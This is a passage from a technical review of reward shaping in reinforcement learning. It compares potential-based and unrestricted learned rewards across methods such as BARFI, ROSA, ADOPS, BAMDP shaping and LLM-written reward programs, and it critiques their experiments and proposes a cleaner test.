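These results apply to agents with permanent limitations. A Q-learner that keeps exploring eventually corrects its mistakes, but a planner limited to two samples per action makes the same kind of error at every move. An unrestricted reward can keep compensating for that error, so its advantage need not shrink with experience. The experiment also did not require the unrestricted reward to preserve the optimal policy, so it does not show how much of the gain a policy-preserving reward could have provided.

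### BARFI and a "potential" that depended on actions

The 2023 paper in which Gupta and colleagues proved Property 1 also introduced a bilevel method, BARFI. It starts from a task reward R and an auxiliary reward f supplied by the designer, and trains the agent on

φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) R + φ₃(s) f,

where the outer loop learns the functions φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. It can therefore reduce or reverse a misleading auxiliary reward, as BiPaRS does, and it can add a reward of its own.

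LIRPG calculates how a reward affects one policy update, while BARFI estimates how it affects the policy that training converges to. When training has converged, the average update Δ(w, φ) to the policy weights w is zero. If φ changes slightly, w must shift so that the update remains zero, which gives

dw/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂w)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ.

For example, with one weight and Δ = φ − 2w, training converges to w = φ/2, and the formula gives dw/dφ = ½ without retracing the training steps. For large networks, BARFI approximates the inverse. It also changes the reward before training has fully converged. In the tests below, the policy received 15 updates between changes to the reward.

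The outer loop also adjusts the learner's discount factor, with a penalty for setting it high. This favours rewards that let the learner succeed without looking far ahead, which should speed up learning.

Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the auxiliary reward, and with a version that they call potential-based shaping:

| Reward | CartPole, helpful f | CartPole, harmful f | MountainCar, f for good pushes | MountainCar, f for speed |
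|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Plain addition | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| "Potential" | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In CartPole, the helpful auxiliary reward gave 5 for each push that matched a well-tuned controller and −1 for any other push. The harmful one reversed the signs. BARFI did well in every column, which suggests that it serves its main purpose of protecting the learner from a poor auxiliary reward.

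The "potential" row does not measure the cost of the restriction. In the first three columns, the auxiliary reward depends on the action, so the shaping reward was

γ f(s′, a′) − f(s, a).

As with look-ahead advice, the terms cancel to leave −f(s, a), which depends on the action the agent has just chosen. The helpful reward therefore lowers the return of a correct push by 5 and raises that of a wrong push by 1. A correct push is then the better choice only if it keeps the pole up for about six more steps than a wrong one, which seldom happens because later pushes can correct a single mistake. The harmful reward raises the return of correct pushes instead. This would explain why the "potential" scores are almost the reverse of those for plain addition.

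Another explanation from Gupta and colleagues is that the shaping reward is slightly negative when the agent makes two correct pushes in a row, which may discourage it. With γ = 0.99, however, the shaping reward is only 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, against a task reward of 1 per step. They also write that there is no prescribed way to build a potential from an action-dependent reward. Look-ahead advice provided one in 2003, but it works only with the changed action rule.

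The last column is a fairer comparison because the car's speed depends only on the state. The potential still scored 0.00, against 0.90 for BARFI. The baselines included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient learner that uses complete returns. Property 1 predicts that a potential cannot change the average update of such a learner, so an agent that has never reached the top of the hill has nothing to learn from. Müller and Kudenko's deep Q-networks did solve Mountain Car with speed as the potential, though their task reward was −1 per step instead of 1 at the top. The 0.00 may therefore be due as much to the learner as to the form of the reward. The table also lacks a row for the task reward alone, so it cannot show whether the potential harmed learning or merely failed to help.

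BARFI adapted its reward in an outer loop, while the potential stayed fixed. Even without an outer loop, potential-based shaping can remove the incentive to collect a state-based bonus repeatedly, because it subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves. In a grid world, Gupta and colleagues gave the agent 50 for entering the centre square and 100 for reaching the goal, and agents trained on the sum of these rewards learned to circle the centre. BARFI learned to penalise the centre, but a fixed potential of 50 there would also have removed the incentive to circle.

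### A second agent that learns the potential

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, compared a learned reward of nearly potential-based form with LIRPG. Their method, ROSA, has two agents. The Controller performs the task, and the Shaper observes the same states and chooses a number x for each. The Controller's shaping reward for a step is

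γ x(s′) − x(s),

so x acts as a potential that changes as the Shaper learns.

The Shaper can also switch its reward on or off in each state, and a penalty for switching it on encourages it to concentrate on the states that matter. In a small maze, a version without the switch needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5.

The switch complicates the guarantee. Suppose x is 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and the shaping reward is on in A but off in B. With γ = 0.95, the Controller receives 0.95 for moving from A to B and loses nothing when it goes back, so it can keep collecting reward by repeating the trip. Mguni and colleagues exclude this case in their proof by requiring x to be zero whenever the switch changes, so the shaping rewards add up to zero over every stretch in which the switch is on. Their published algorithm has no step that enforces this requirement.

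Two settings in the experiments also depart from the potential-based form:

- The shaping reward used a discount factor of 0.95 and the learner used 0.99. The difference amounts to an extra penalty of 0.04x(s′) per step, or 0.2 when x is 5.
- The program rescaled the rewards and clipped them to between −1 and 1. If the potential rises by 0.8 on each of three steps and then falls by 2.4 in one, clipping reduces the loss to 1, and the Controller keeps 1.4.

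ROSA's reward is potential-based in the proof but only approximately potential-based in the experiments, so we cannot attribute its results to the restricted form alone.

Mguni and colleagues trained all of ROSA's policies with PPO. They compared ROSA with LIRPG, PPO without shaping and two curiosity methods, and in Cartpole also with BiPaRS. ROSA learned much better than the best of these in Cartpole and the Atari game Gravitar, and about as well as the best in Solaris and Super Mario. It also solved a maze that the other methods failed to solve, in which the agent had to pass through a gateway between two rooms.

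Unlike LIRPG, the Shaper had an objective that included a bonus whenever the Controller visited an unfamiliar state, so it learned to encourage the Controller to explore. On a 25 by 25 grid, PPO learned best when ROSA used a sophisticated novelty bonus, less well with a simple count of visits, and less well still with no bonus, although even then it beat PPO alone. The bonus therefore accounts for part of ROSA's gain. An informative comparison of potential-based and unrestricted rewards would give LIRPG the same bonus.

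Mguni and colleagues also claim, in a proposition, that after some finite number of updates the Controller's return is at least as high as it would have been without the Shaper. That number can be arbitrarily large, so the proposition does not establish that learning is faster.

### Potentials and LIRPG as baselines

In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained PPO separately with potential-based shaping, LIRPG, a bonus for rare events and their own method, MBRD. MBRD builds its reward from events that the designer lists in advance, such as eating an apple or drinking water. An outer loop learns a weight for each event, and the agent trains only on the weighted sum.

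MBRD calculates two policy gradients, one for the task reward and one for the learned reward, and adjusts the weights so that the gradients point in similar directions. If eating an apple tends to precede a task reward, a positive weight on apples moves the policy in the same direction as the task reward would. LIRPG computes almost the same quantity, but evaluates the task gradient after the policy update.

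The tests ran for 2 to 4 million steps in each of three small grid worlds and for 3 million steps on each of two simulated robots, Hopper and Swimmer. MBRD learned faster and reached higher task returns than every baseline in all five. In one grid world, the agent received its reward ten steps after eating an apple or poison. In another, it had to drink before it could eat successfully, but only eating earned a reward.

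In the robot tasks, the agent received its total task reward only at the end of an episode. However, the events were ranges of the original reward at each step, with 11 ranges for Hopper and 8 for Swimmer. MBRD could therefore recover most of the step-by-step reward that the test was supposed to withhold. For Hopper, it favoured the events that corresponded to clearly positive original rewards. Wang and colleagues do not state which potential they used for the potential-based baseline, so its lower performance is weak evidence about the effect of the restriction.

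Devidze compared potential-based and unrestricted rewards when the designer already knows the solution. In the four-room grid, Q-learning was faster with V∗ as the potential than with the reward from ExpRD. Both rewards were designed with the same knowledge, so this comparison avoids the problem that affects MBRD. But ExpRD does not optimise learning speed directly, so it may not find the unrestricted reward that gives the fastest learning.

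The thesis also includes ExploRS, in which the agent learns its own reward and adds an exploration bonus. Devidze tested it with policy-gradient learning on a chain of states, the four-room grid and the line with a key, each with and without states that distract the agent. Devidze also tested it with Q-learning on the chain. Like ROSA, ExploRS combines a learned reward with a novelty signal, so a comparison with a potential-based reward would need to give both methods the same signal.

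### Differences other than the form of the reward

The comparisons disagree about which form is better, and in most of them the two rewards also came from different sources.

| Comparison | Source of the potential | Source of the other reward | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorg and colleagues, marble maze | PGRD or SARSA(λ) | PGRD | Unrestricted |
| Gupta and colleagues, MountainCar with speed | Speed, fixed | Speed, weighted by an outer loop | Unrestricted |
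| Mguni and colleagues, games and Cartpole | A second agent with a novelty bonus | Several methods, including LIRPG | Near-potential, or level with the best baseline |
| Wang and colleagues, grids and robots | Not stated | Weights on listed events | Unrestricted |
| Devidze, four rooms | V∗ | ExpRD, with full knowledge | Potential |
| Schubert and colleagues, robot pushing | A hand-made plan | The same plan | Relaxed reward |

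Unequal tuning, as in LIRPG's Atari tests, can produce a difference in results even when the rewards are equally good. Potentials also need tuning, because adding a constant to one can determine whether an agent learns at all. An experiment that tries one potential at one scale may therefore show little of what potential-based rewards can do.

The BARFI table reports the return agents achieved, which does not measure how quickly they learned. Two agents that both reach 500 in CartPole may have needed very different amounts of experience. An outer loop that scores only the final policy has the same weakness. BARFI's penalty on the discount factor partly avoids this problem, since a good potential also lets a learner use a shorter horizon.

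### An experiment that would isolate the cost

A clean test needs one network, one outer loop and one learner, with a single setting that determines whether the reward must be potential-based. One way is to let the network produce two outputs, h and e, and to define the reward as

F(s, a, s′) = γh(s′) − h(s) + κ e(s, a, s′).

F is a potential-based reward when κ = 0 and can be any reward for a transition when κ = 1, because h can then be zero everywhere and e can supply the whole reward. Both versions receive the same inputs, and h is zero in final states. If e starts at zero, both searches begin with the same reward.

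The outer loop should train new learners on each candidate reward and score the reward by the area under their task-return curve. Comparing only these scores is preferable to using a gradient like LIRPG's, which can put the potential-based version at a disadvantage. The potential-based and unrestricted versions should get the same number of training runs and the same number of settings to tune, including the learner's starting values.

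Even then, the larger class may be harder to search. The researcher can check this by starting a second search with κ = 1 from the best potential that the first search found. Any improvement then comes from e, and repeating the test with larger search budgets shows whether the gap is still changing. In small tasks, a third search could reject every reward that changes the optimal policy, which would give an estimate of S₂ and so separate the two parts of the lost learning speed.

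Final scores should come from new learners on tasks that the outer loop has not used, since a flexible reward can fit the quirks of its training tasks. Some tasks should also have known answers. In the ten-square corridor with a table of zeros, neither form can reach the goal in fewer than 37.5 steps on average, so a gap between them would mean the search had failed. There should be a gap in the marble maze with a sampling planner, where an unrestricted reward should do better.

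The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gap. If the area under the curve lies between 0 and 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 16 runs per version, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 250. The test should also cover several learners, such as tabular Q-learning, PPO with a critic and REINFORCE, because a potential affects each differently.

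## Whether preserving the optimal policy costs too much in practice

The existing comparisons do not show how much learning speed designers lose by using potentials. Designers would not need to know this if a program could convert any reward into a policy-preserving form and keep its useful guidance. Researchers have proposed several such conversions since 2015, with mixed results.

### Converting advice into a potential

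Designers often know which actions to encourage, but it is awkward to express this as a potential. With look-ahead advice, raising an action's potential lowers the reward for taking it, so the designer also has to change how the agent chooses actions.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, let the designer write the advice as an ordinary reward A(s, a). While the agent learns its Q-values, the program learns a second value function Φ on the negative of the advice:

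Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is a step size and a′ is the agent's next action. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where each potential is the value Φ had when the agent chose that action. Once Φ has settled, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) plus the average of γΦ(s′, a′), so the average shaping reward is the advice A(s, a). They also argued that shaping lowers each Q-value only by the initial potential, so the optimal policy should stay the same if Φ starts at zero.

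The first test of the method used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the advice directly got worse over time because they found a loop that kept giving them reward. Agents with the converted advice learned much faster than agents without any. In a second task, the agent balanced a pole for up to 10,000 steps, and the advice rewarded pushes towards the side on which the pole was leaning. The table gives the average number of steps per episode over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

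| Shaping | Best discount factor for each method | Discount factor 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,122 | 3,122 |
| Advice added directly | 6,821 | 3,405 |
| Converted advice | 9,181 | 5,228 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 8,292 | 2,118 |

In these results, converting the advice to potential-based form seems to speed up learning. But the advice did not oppose the goal in either task, so the tests did not show whether the guarantee of preserving the optimal policy held.

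Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that the 2015 method does not preserve the optimal policy. The 2015 argument is correct only for the first step of training. When an agent reaches a state at time t, its Q-values are lowered by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which by then is minus the discounted total of the advice still to come. The agent therefore ranks actions by task return plus future advice, just as if it received the advice directly. This follows from the method's aim, because a shaping reward that equals the advice A on average changes the optimal policy whenever A does.

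A test on a 2 by 2 grid confirmed the flaw, using advice that gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Agents given this advice in potential-based form did not converge on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back to the Q-value when the agent chooses an action restored the guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved, and the corrected agents found that policy. When the advice was good, however, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without any advice.

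For example, suppose an advised action ends the episode, earns no task reward and has advice of 1, and both step sizes are ½. The corrected agent compares the value in the last column with 0, the value for an untried action.

| Tries of the advised action | Φ | Q | Q + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.875 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Many | −1 | 1 | 0 |

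The shaping reward uses the old potential, while the correction uses the new one, which is lower, so the advised action looks worse than an untried one until both columns settle. After that, the advice has no effect. Without the correction, the agent would compare actions by the Q column, which rises to 1, and would end up preferring this worthless action to one with a true value of 0.9. Behboudian and colleagues then dropped the potential form and let the advice bias the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that fades to zero during training.

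### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Exploration bonuses are harder to convert than fixed advice, because they change as the agent sees more of the environment. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this by delaying the subtraction. The agent receives its ordinary bonus Fᵢ at each step i until the last step T of the episode, when it receives

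−(F₀/γ^T + F₁/γ^(T−1) + … + F₍T₋₁₎/γ).

In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, an agent earned a bonus of 1 for each of three new squares and then returned to an old one. If the episode ends there, the converted bonuses are 1, 1, 1 and −3.72, and their discounted total is zero. At any point in the episode, the bonuses still to come cancel with the part of the final deduction that offsets them. The rest of the deduction offsets earlier bonuses, and the agent can no longer change it. The proof requires that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions.

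They tested the conversion in Cliff Walking and in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must use a key to get through a door. They report that it kept agents from settling on suboptimal policies and sometimes sped up training.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalised the method to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward a fixed number of steps later. A delay of 10 steps worked best. In every configuration of one small test environment, agents with this delay converged or nearly converged faster than agents with any other method, including the raw bonus, and their final policies were statistically tied for best.

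The result did not carry over to a harder environment, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents rarely find any reward without an exploration bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus called random network distillation (RND) on this game. The bonus is the error of a network that learns to predict the outputs of a fixed random network, so it is high in unfamiliar states. The paper tried three ways of converting the bonus to preserve the optimal policy, which were subtracting it again at the end of the episode, subtracting it again after a delay, and fading out its weight. None outperformed the raw bonus.

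Long episodes may explain part of this. With γ = 0.99, an agent that collects a bonus of 1 a thousand steps before the end must receive an offsetting penalty of about 23,000 in a single step, which is hard for a critic to learn. If the penalty comes ten steps after the bonus, it is only 1.1, but a learner that looks much further than ten steps ahead then has almost no reason to seek the bonus.

Forbes and colleagues therefore left the potential-based class and proposed ADOPS, which changes a bonus only where it would change which action is best. Let V be the task value of the best action in a state and Q the task value of the action taken. Let I be the largest total bonus the agent can collect from the state while acting optimally on the task, and I′ the same total from the next state. In its ideal form, the rule is:

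- If the action is suboptimal, lower its bonus, if necessary, to just below (V − Q) + I − γI′.
- If the action is optimal, raise its bonus, if necessary, to I − γI′.

For example, suppose the best action is worth 1 and another is worth 0.6, with I = 0.5 and γI′ = 0.2. The limit on the second action's bonus is 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.7. A bonus of 0.3 would stay as it is. A bonus of 0.9 would give the second action a total of 1.7 against 1.5 for the best action, so the rule cuts the bonus to just below 0.7. Even then, the second action brings almost 0.9 in total bonuses against 0.5 for the best action. A potential would have to make these bonus totals equal.

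They report that ADOPS outperformed both the raw bonus and the three earlier conversions in Montezuma's Revenge. This suggests that the loss in this game came from the particular conversions, not from preserving the optimal policy, and so would belong to the S₂ − S₁ part of the total loss. However, the evidence covers only one game and one bonus, and a converted bonus is only one of many possible potentials.

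The guarantee also weakens in practice. Knowing V and Q exactly would mean the task was already solved, so ADOPS uses the critic's estimates. Before the agent has found any reward, those estimates are about equal for all actions, and a rule based on them would cut hardly any bonuses. That may be why ADOPS can explore as well as the raw bonus, but it also means the guarantee has little effect during this period.

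### Potentials over the agent's whole history

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) keep the potential form but change what the potential depends on. They treat learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), whose state includes everything the agent has observed since training began. The agent starts with probabilities for the tasks it might face. A learning algorithm is then a policy in this process, and the best one has the highest expected return over all of its training.

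If h is the history so far and h′ the history after the next step, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

The terms cancel over all of training, so every learning algorithm's return changes by the same amount and the best one stays the best. Lidayan and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form will, for some distribution of tasks, favour an algorithm that isn't the best.

Such a potential can reward an agent for gathering information, such as trying object A in the earlier task with three objects. Lidayan and colleagues do not reset the potential between episodes, because what the agent learns in one episode remains useful in the next. They criticise taking back the added reward at the end of the episode for the same reason.

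An ordinary learner compares policies by their returns within an episode, where the leftover term no longer vanishes, so the learner can favour a worse policy that keeps raising Φ. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this distortion fades if Φ is bounded and never falls. Such a potential can rise by a given amount only a limited number of times, so the advantage it gives any policy approaches zero.

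An experiment with 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried, a new lever earns a shaping reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n and an old one earns 0.9n − n. The new lever's shaping reward is always 0.9 higher, and once the agent has tried them all, every lever earns the same one. Over 32 runs, deep Q-networks with this potential tried more levers than those without it and still settled on the correct one. Agents that received a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the correct lever and others.

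Their test on Mountain Car, with PPO and ten runs per reward, compared three uses of the car's displacement from the bottom of the valley:

- As a plain bonus, it led the agent to avoid the goal, because staying in the valley kept the bonus coming.
- As a state potential, it preserved the optimal policy but did not help, possibly because the agent loses the reward whenever the car rolls back, as it must to gain speed.
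- As a history potential, based on a smoothed record of the largest displacement so far, it helped the agent reach the goal sooner without avoiding it.

History potentials can also help an outer loop that searches for a learning algorithm. In a third test, the outer loop trained an agent to choose between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls per task. A potential equal to the number of times the agent had pulled the first machine to pay out sped up the search, and the agent still learned the best strategy. Adding the same number as a plain bonus instead produced an agent that kept choosing that machine even when it was the worse one.

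These tasks are small, and designing the potential for Mountain Car required some insight into how the car gets up the hill. Still, they show that part of the learning speed lost with state potentials is lost because those potentials depend only on the state. A designer can recover that part by letting the potential depend on more than the state, while keeping the potential-based form.

### Starting values and short training budgets

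One argument against the restriction is that, by Wiewiora's theorem, a learned reward in potential form has the same effect as setting the agent's starting values, which is simpler.

This is correct for tabular learning with a fixed potential, but it does not show that the restriction slows learning, since no reward of any form could speed up learning more than a good potential does in the ten-square corridor. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, or potentials that change during training or depend on the agent's history.

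The argument against the restriction is much stronger for learners that make little use of starting values, such as policy-gradient methods that use complete returns and the planners in the marble maze. For them, the restriction excludes most or all of the rewards that would help.

The restriction to potential-based rewards is useful even when training stops long before the agent reaches an optimal policy, as it does for many agents. The potential form preserves the differences in return between policies, as well as which policies are optimal. If a change to the policy raises the shaped return by 0.1, it raises the task return by 0.1 too, at any point in training.

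Weaker guarantees do not ensure that an agent that improves its shaped return also improves its task return. ADOPS keeps the best actions best but may reorder the others, and the relaxed rewards for robots preserve only where the agent ends up. If training stops early, the agent may therefore have improved its shaped return and lowered its task return. Short training budgets are a stronger objection to these methods than to potentials.

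The same property is also a drawback, because it leaves all policies that miss the goal tied. When training time is limited, the choice of reward form depends on whether the agent can find the task reward with a potential's help. If it can, another form would add little. If it can't, as seems to have happened with the converted bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may need rewards that reorder the policies.

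### Loops and untested tasks

The usual argument for the restriction is that other bonuses can create loops. This happened to the bicycle, the agents on the 20 by 20 grid and the car in the valley, and with the plain distance bonus that failed in all 20 runs. Exploration bonuses can fail in the same way. An agent rewarded for unpredictable observations may keep watching a screen that shows random images, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Agents with RND in Montezuma's Revenge tend to seek out danger for its own sake.

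Loops are avoidable, though. An agent cannot collect a bonus repeatedly if the program gives it only once per episode, and an outer loop can learn to remove a harmful bonus, as BARFI did. But a one-time bonus can still lead the agent to the wrong corner, and an outer loop corrects a reward only after agents have trained on it and failed. Both potentials in the lava task increased early deaths, so the potential form doesn't prevent every kind of harm either.

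The other argument for the restriction is that its guarantee also holds on tasks where nobody has tested the reward. This matters most for learned rewards, which designers often want to reuse. Both potential-based and unrestricted learned rewards can transfer badly, as the hallway potential and the Meta-World rewards did. More training can make up for the time lost to a bad potential, but an agent with a bad unrestricted reward may keep the wrong policy however long it trains.

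Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if the program meets certain conditions, and published methods have often failed to do so. The proof of Harutyunyan and colleagues contained an error that took five years to correct. ROSA clipped its shaping rewards. The "potential" in the BARFI comparison depended on the action, but the method didn't use the rule for choosing actions that such a potential requires.

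Designers can check for many of these errors without training an agent. They can record several episodes from the same starting state and add up the discounted shaping rewards in each. If the reward is potential-based and final states have a potential of zero, every total is −Φ(s₀). If the totals differ, there is an error in the program or the proof. An unrestricted reward has no comparable test, so a designer can only train agents on it and measure their return on the task reward, which gives no information about tasks outside the test set.

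### Rewards written by language models

Many designers now ask a language model to write the reward. Wang, Tang and colleagues (*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, 2026) did this without the potential-based restriction. The language model writes a reward function as a program from a description of the task, and PPO trains an agent on it for 500 episodes. Automatic checks then test for signs of problems, such as a high shaped reward with a low success rate. The language model receives the results and revises its program up to three times before a final run of 3,000 episodes.

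The main tests used small grid tasks. The table gives the average success rate over ten runs for four of them.

| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey, agents without shaping succeeded only 4.7% of the time even after 4,500 training episodes, the same total as the revised method. But in LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without shaping. One reward program for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In a separate DoorKey experiment, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward programs and five random seeds, and about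 96% of the variation in success came from the choice of program.

The checks are less reliable than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues switched off the check for high reward with low success, success in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, though over only three runs. In walking tasks for simulated robots, which have no success signal, this check raised a false alarm in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. They also compared first attempts with revisions when both used the same detailed instructions, testing three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so much of the gain seems to come from better instructions rather than from diagnosing each failure.

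The experiments show that unrestricted rewards can help a lot in tasks where an agent rarely succeeds without shaping. They did not test a potential-based reward, so they don't show whether the restriction would have reduced that gain.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) restrict the learned reward to the potential-based form. A language model breaks the task into subgoals and scores, from 0 to 1, how close each state s is to the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant c, and the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g). They argue that wrong scores in any state can then slow learning, with no limit on how much, but cannot change the optimal policy. They recommend that designers of such systems either use the potential-based form or explain why they need a more general reward.

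The guarantee as they implemented it has two gaps. The first is at the end of the episode, where the final state keeps its potential. They checked the theorem on a task with three states, in which the best policy takes two steps and returns 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, they report that this return falls to 0.71. It should fall by Φ(s₀) = 1, to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the final state's leftover term, γ²Φ(s₂). None of the four potentials they tried changed the best policy, but a potential of −10 in the final state would. Before Φ(s₀) is subtracted, finishing would then return −7.2, while a policy that never finishes would return at least −1. The language model's scores are never negative, so in practice the error would favour ending an episode early in a state with a high score.

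The second gap in the guarantee appears when the subgoal changes. Suppose a state in which the agent has the key scores 1 for "pick up the key" but 0.2 for "open the door". The agent has been rewarded for the rise to 1, but the next step subtracts only 0.2, so without discounting it keeps a bonus of 0.8 for completing the subgoal. This bonus may help the agent, as breadcrumbs do, but the guarantee no longer applies, and if a revised plan repeats a subgoal, the agent may be able to collect the bonus again. The designer can close this gap by using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), and can close the first gap by giving final states a potential of zero.

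Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet measured how the potential affects learning speed. Their only training experiment used a 6 by 6 version of DoorKey, with three runs of 30,000 steps for each method, and they turned shaping off by setting c to 0. With shaping, each step would have needed about two language model calls on an ordinary processor, and training would have taken weeks. Agents with subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time, against 28.1% for plain PPO, with overlapping confidence intervals. These agents spent all of training on the first subgoal, because the language model's wording did not match the phrases the program checked for to mark a subgoal complete. Since a potential depends only on the state and the subgoal, a program could score each pair once and store the result, which might make the missing experiment practical in a grid this small.
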